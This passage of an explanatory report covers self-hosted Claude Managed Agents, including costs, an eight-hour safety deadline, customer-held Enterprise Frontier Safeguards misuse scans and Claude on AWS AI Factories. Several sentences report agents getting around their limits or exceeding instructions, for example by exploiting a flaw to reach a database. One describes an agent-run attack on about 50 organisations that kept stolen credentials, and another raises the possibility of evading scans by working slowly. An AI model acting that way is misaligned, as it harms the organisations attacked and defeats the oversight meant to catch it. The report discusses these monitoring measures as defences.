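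A customer that self-hosts loses an outside observer. Anthropic runs agents for many companies, so it might recognise an attack it has already seen elsewhere, while a single company sees only its own agents. Anthropic also can't look up a failed session, so a customer who asks for help has to send the relevant part of the log. If an agent on a Bedrock installation finds a way around its limits, Anthropic may never learn of it unless the customer reports it, which makes the behaviour harder to correct in later models.

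In return, the customer can compare an agent's commands with its own firewall, login and database records, most of which Anthropic never had. For a bank with security staff on duty day and night, this could easily be more useful than Anthropic's monitoring from outside. A firm where nobody reads the logs loses some of Anthropic's oversight and gets little in exchange.

### The eight-hour condition

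The New Stack, a technology news site, reported a further duty on 13 November. According to its headline, self-hosting customers have "8 hours to act if it flags a safety risk in the software". Owen (2026), in *What self-hosted Claude Managed Agents means for you*, works from this headline and lists what it leaves open:

- what counts as a safety risk, and whether Anthropic is the one that flags it
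- whether acting means installing an update, switching off a feature or stopping the agents
- what happens to a customer who misses the deadline

Only the headline is known, and neither Vonk nor KIberblick mentions the condition. The words "in the software" suggest a flaw in the server that Anthropic supplies, but Owen notes that a safety risk could also mean an agent behaving in ways it shouldn't. A company would need the exact terms from its account team before planning around either reading.

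Anthropic could have difficulty enforcing the deadline. It reportedly has no remote access, so it couldn't install an update or shut the server down itself. It could refuse model requests sent to its own API, but for a customer on Bedrock, it would probably have to rely on the contract.

If the condition works as the headline suggests, office hours won't be enough. A team that works from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., Monday to Friday, would have some working time before the eight-hour deadline only if the warning was sent between 1 a.m. and 5 p.m. on a weekday. That covers 80 of the week's 168 hours. If the warning was sent in the other 88 hours, or 52% of the week, the deadline would pass before anyone was at work.

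A German company could fare worse, because 9 a.m. in San Francisco, where Anthropic is based, is usually 6 p.m. in Germany. If Anthropic sends a warning between 9 a.m. and 4 p.m. San Francisco time, the deadline passes before the German office opens the next morning.

Owen concludes that a customer needs someone on call with the authority to act, a way to install updates within hours, and a tested way to stop the agents. Anthropic says that on the hosted service, an interrupt stops a running agent but doesn't end a workflow the agent has started. Shutting down a self-hosted server would stop the agent loops, but a command already running in a sandbox might continue until someone stops the worker too. Owen suggests trying the whole procedure on a random evening and timing it.

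### What self-hosting costs

KIberblick reports that Anthropic had published no price or licence fee for the server software by 13 November. Anthropic's documentation overview still listed no price or fee in early December. Customers pay their model provider for tokens as usual.

The hosted service's runtime fee was $0.08 an hour in April, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Managed Agents bring execution and control to AI agent workflows* (2026). Anthropic's release notes for the last third of October list no change to it, but that doesn't confirm the current price, so a customer should check before budgeting. At the April rate, 1,000 sessions of two hours each cost

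1,000 × 2 × $0.08 = $160.

The table extends this to larger numbers of sessions. The last column assumes that they are spread evenly over a month of 730 hours.

| Two-hour sessions a month | Hosted runtime fee | Sessions running at once, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $160 | 3 |
| 10,000 | $1,600 | 27 |
| 100,000 | $16,000 | 274 |

If an engineer costs the company $12,500 a month for 160 hours of work, the $160 would pay for about two hours of that engineer's time, which is unlikely to cover a month of updates, backups and alerts. At that rate, if the service takes a tenth of the engineer's time, the company needs about 7,800 two-hour sessions a month for the saved fee to cover that cost. A full-time engineer would raise the number to about 78,000, and on-call duty would raise it further.

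The company also has to pay for machines. With 1,000 sessions a month, an average of only about three run at once, but nightly builds tend to fail at around the same time. Keeping ten worker machines on all month, at an assumed $0.05 an hour each, would cost $365, more than twice the runtime fee. Switching them off during the day would save much of that but take some extra set-up work. The server and database also need machines that stay on.

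The runtime fee is small compared with the cost of the model. The build repair from the earlier example sends 930,000 tokens to the provider. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, 1,000 such repairs cost $4,650 for input alone. Prompt caching discounts text that the provider has recently processed. If repeated text costs a tenth of the normal price, the total falls to $735, still more than four times the runtime fee. Self-hosting doesn't remove this cost, so a company that wants to save money would do better to make its agents read less.

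All of this assumes that the server software is free. If Anthropic charges for it, self-hosting becomes harder to justify on cost.

### Which organisations it suits

KIberblick recommends the release mainly to companies whose agents need access to internal systems and whose privacy or compliance staff don't want a US provider to hold the session history. It considers running the service too much work for small teams. Owen similarly thinks that the eight-hour condition may make the hosted service a better choice for a small team without an on-call rota, while a large organisation used to handling security incidents may find the deadline manageable.

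These recommendations seem right, though size matters less than whether the company already has the staff. A 50-person payments firm with engineers on call every night could maintain the server more easily than a large manufacturer whose IT department stops work at five. A company that already runs PostgreSQL and Kubernetes also has much less to learn.

Self-hosted sandboxes are probably enough for a company that only needs to keep its repositories and run its commands on its own machines. It would still have to secure the workers, but Anthropic would update the harness and maintain the session database. A company that can't leave its transcripts with Anthropic has to either find staff to run self-hosted Managed Agents or keep its agents away from the sensitive systems.

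## Late November and December 2026: customer-held safety records and Claude on-premise

Two more releases came within three weeks of the self-hosted beta. On 23 November Anthropic opened a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets customers hold the records Anthropic needs for misuse checks on its most capable models. On 2 December Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced that companies can run Claude inside their own data centres. AWS also opened a preview of a Managed Agents service that it operates itself.

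### The 30-day rule

Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models with extra data rules, which so far are the Fable and Mythos models released since 9 June 2026. By default, the provider keeps their prompts and responses for at least 30 days, both on Anthropic's API and on the cloud platforms. Anthropic says this was a change only for customers with zero data retention (ZDR).

Anthropic introduced the rule because a check that looks at one request and then discards it can miss an attack spread over many requests. A thief with a stolen API key might ask for a network scan in one session and a login script in another. Each request would look like ordinary engineering work, and the pattern would appear only when a program compared them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) cites a real operation against about 50 organisations, in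 which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* reports that Anthropic had expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk. Many regulated companies accepted the security argument but still couldn't use the models, because they had to notify their own customers and change contracts if Anthropic held their data. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) adds that Anthropic argued for keeping data for "a meaningful period of time" but never explained why that should be 30 days.

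### How customers hold the records themselves

EFS keeps the 30 days but moves the records. For the stolen key, it would work like this:

1. **Storage.** Each prompt and response goes into the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's key. Anthropic and the cloud company keep no copy after the transfer.
2. **Scan.** Anthropic's software, run by the cloud service, does occasional 15-minute scans of the stored records and looks for patterns across sessions.
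3. **Alert.** If the software connects the network scan with the login script, it creates a "Safety Case". The customer's security team can fetch this from storage or through an API. It contains no prompts or responses.
4. **Review.** The team looks up the conversations and decides what to do, such as revoking the key.

The scanning software has to read the full text, but no employee of Anthropic or the cloud company can. Metz reports that Anthropic also receives an alert, but without access to the data behind it.

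*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic's September announcement of EFS, presents customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as three separate options. A company that chooses only customer-owned storage hasn't ruled out human review at Anthropic.

EFS is free, but the cloud company charges for storage and data transfers. The build repair from the earlier example sends 930,000 tokens to the model, or about 3.7 megabytes. If the store keeps every request in full, 1,000 repairs a month take up 3.7 gigabytes. At an assumed $0.03 per gigabyte, that costs 11 cents a month before transfer charges.

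Customers will spend more on staff time because they have to read the alerts and sort out the false ones. Anthropic's announcement gives no figures for how many attacks the scans catch or how often they raise a false alarm. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic hasn't disclosed how far back the scans go, so customers can't tell whether an attacker could avoid detection by working slowly.

EFS could partly replace the outside observer that companies lose when they host their own agents. The scans also check for agents that exceed their instructions, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. But they cover only prompts and responses, not what happens inside the sandbox.

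### What the rule means for self-hosted agents

Anthropic now calls its older agreement Legacy ZDR, to distinguish it from the version that comes with EFS. Legacy ZDR doesn't require anyone to store the conversation, but under EFS the customer has to keep the records and Anthropic stores nothing.

A self-hosting company with Legacy ZDR can't simply switch its agents to Fable. Anthropic's API rejects requests to Claude Fable 5, for instance, if the customer's retention settings don't meet the rule, so an agent would fail at its first model call. Such a company has three documented choices on Anthropic's API:

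- It can use a model outside the rule, such as Claude Opus 5.5, and keep its ZDR agreement as it is.
- It can turn on 30-day retention for a single workspace, which is a subdivision of its API account, and use Fable only there. Its other workspaces keep Legacy ZDR.
- If Anthropic considers it eligible, it can use Fable with ZDR for a limited time, as a transition to EFS. This covers only a company's internal applications, so it would suit a company repairing its own builds better than a software firm running agents for ten clients.

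It is less clear whether the company could choose EFS instead. Anthropic excludes Managed Agents from both kinds of ZDR, except for self-hosted Managed Agents under Legacy ZDR. Read literally, that leaves the self-hosted version outside EFS.

It could still work technically, because the server's model requests are ordinary Messages API calls, which EFS covers. Anthropic's statement that its own Managed Agents service runs no sessions under EFS doesn't apply to a server run by the customer. Both products are in beta, so the documentation may not yet address using them together. But a request could succeed even if the agreement doesn't cover it, so a bank should get a written answer before it sends client files to Fable this way.

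The exclusion also affects companies that haven't considered self-hosting. A bank that adopts EFS to use Fable can no longer run agents on Anthropic's hosted service under that arrangement, so it would have to move those agents elsewhere or leave them under different retention terms.

The position looks better with Amazon Bedrock as the model provider. The 30-day rule still applies to Fable, but the records stay in AWS's environment. AWS also runs the EFS checks there, so the data doesn't go to Anthropic. Anthropic's table of exclusions covers only its own API, so a customer would have to ask AWS whether EFS on Bedrock accepts requests from a self-hosted server.

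Even then, a company with its own hardware would have a 30-day copy of its Fable conversations in a cloud account, because EFS currently stores the records in Amazon's or Google's cloud storage.

### Claude on AWS AI Factories

An AI Factory is a set of machines and services that AWS installs and runs in a customer's data centre. AWS first offered it in December 2025. Amazon's *New AWS AI Factories transform customers’ existing infrastructure into high-performance AI environments* compares it to a private AWS Region (a Region is a group of data centres from which AWS sells its cloud services). The customer supplies the space, power and network connection, while AWS maintains the system and supplies the chips, either its own Trainium or Nvidia's.

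This equipment has been able to run Claude since 2 December 2026. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) describes this as the first time Claude has run inside customers' own data centres. Prompts and responses stay on the machines there during processing. A customer can have an AI Factory to itself or share it with organisations it trusts, such as other government agencies in the same country.

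The models include Opus, Sonnet, Haiku and Fable, though *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Fable is available only in a limited number of regions. Customers don't get a copy of the model to run as they like, and Enter.co's *Claude en centros de datos* stresses that this is not a download. AWS operates the equipment and had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

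It's unclear whether anyone runs Claude on-premise yet. Wheatley describes the Turkish bank Akbank as already doing so, but Amazon lists it among organisations "looking to" do so. Turkish rules require banks to keep their systems and data in the country, which would explain Akbank's interest. According to Infobae's *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (2026), the Brazilian oil company Petrobras is only exploring the idea and still has to assess the technology and the economics.

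### Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock

In the same announcement, AWS introduced Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock, in which AWS runs Anthropic's harness itself. Customers could already use Managed Agents on the Claude Platform on AWS, but Anthropic is the data processor there. Amazon calls the new service a preview, and Anthropic lists it as a beta that works with all models.

Computertrends' *AWS nasadí modely Claude přímo v datacentrech zákazníků* describes how AWS and the customer divide the work. AWS starts the agents and stores their memories and session history. The agents' tools and code stay in the customer's AWS account, where the customer sets each agent's permissions with the same system it uses for other AWS services. None of the data goes to Anthropic.

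This split closely resembles Anthropic's May arrangement, with AWS in Anthropic's place. A company that already keeps its repositories on AWS would not have to involve another outside company or update a server. But its transcripts would be stored with AWS instead of in its own database.

### Whether a self-hosted server can use an AI Factory

A company could in principle combine the November server with an AI Factory to keep the harness, history, sandbox and model all in its own building. This is a reasonable inference from the shared interface, but neither Anthropic nor AWS appears to have confirmed that it works.

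The server already accepts Bedrock as a model provider, and AWS offers Claude on an AI Factory through the same Bedrock APIs as in its cloud. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* describes Bedrock requests as having the same form as requests to Anthropic's own API. Claude Code is a close precedent because it makes its own model requests, as the Managed Agents server does, and Computertrends reports that customers can set it to use an AI Factory through Bedrock.

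The most likely obstacle is minor. The server has to accept the AI Factory's network address and login method, but it may have been written only for AWS's public regions. If so, the customer could perhaps relay the requests through a gateway. The private beta's terms could also rule out the combination, so a company should ask both suppliers before ordering equipment.

If it works, the build repair would run without sending any model requests off the site, though web searches and calls to other companies' MCP servers would still go outside it.

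Fable may be an exception because of the 30-day rule. If AWS keeps those records in one of its cloud regions, the text would leave the building. A company that needs everything to stay inside would have to ask AWS where an AI Factory stores the records, or use a model the rule doesn't cover.

The company could test the arrangement by blocking the server's outgoing connections to anything outside the site, then running a build repair against an internal git server. If the repair finishes, the agent didn't need an outside model. The test wouldn't cover traffic that the AI Factory sends to AWS, which would need a separate check.

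### Which company the customer has to trust

A self-hosting customer that uses Anthropic's API has to trust Anthropic with the text of its model requests. If its server uses Bedrock, it has to trust Amazon instead, and Anthropic's staff have no access to the machines. Either way, the customer also relies on Anthropic's server software to handle its credentials, but it can watch that software's connections in its own firewall.

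Customers of the Bedrock agent service have to trust AWS with nearly everything, because AWS runs the harness and the model and stores the history. AWS says its operators can't read the session data, and that a design it calls Zero Operator Access keeps its staff away from data while Claude processes it. Enter.co points out that the security promises in the December announcement are the companies' own statements. Customers can't confirm them by inspecting AWS's data centres, so they would have to rely on the contract and any audits AWS makes available.

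An AI Factory runs the model in the customer's building, but AWS still operates the system. The customer controls physical access and the network cables but can't look inside the system, and the promise that nobody at AWS can read the data still depends on AWS's own hardware. This arrangement should satisfy a rule like Turkey's about where data must be, but it does less for a company that objects to having a US supplier operate the system at all.

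Companies that can't leave transcripts with Anthropic can use the Bedrock service instead of running their own server. For a small team that already trusts AWS with its code, it's probably the better choice once it is out of preview. A self-hosted server combined with an AI Factory would keep more in-house, but the customer would need staff for the server, data centre space for the AI Factory and enough work for Claude to justify both.
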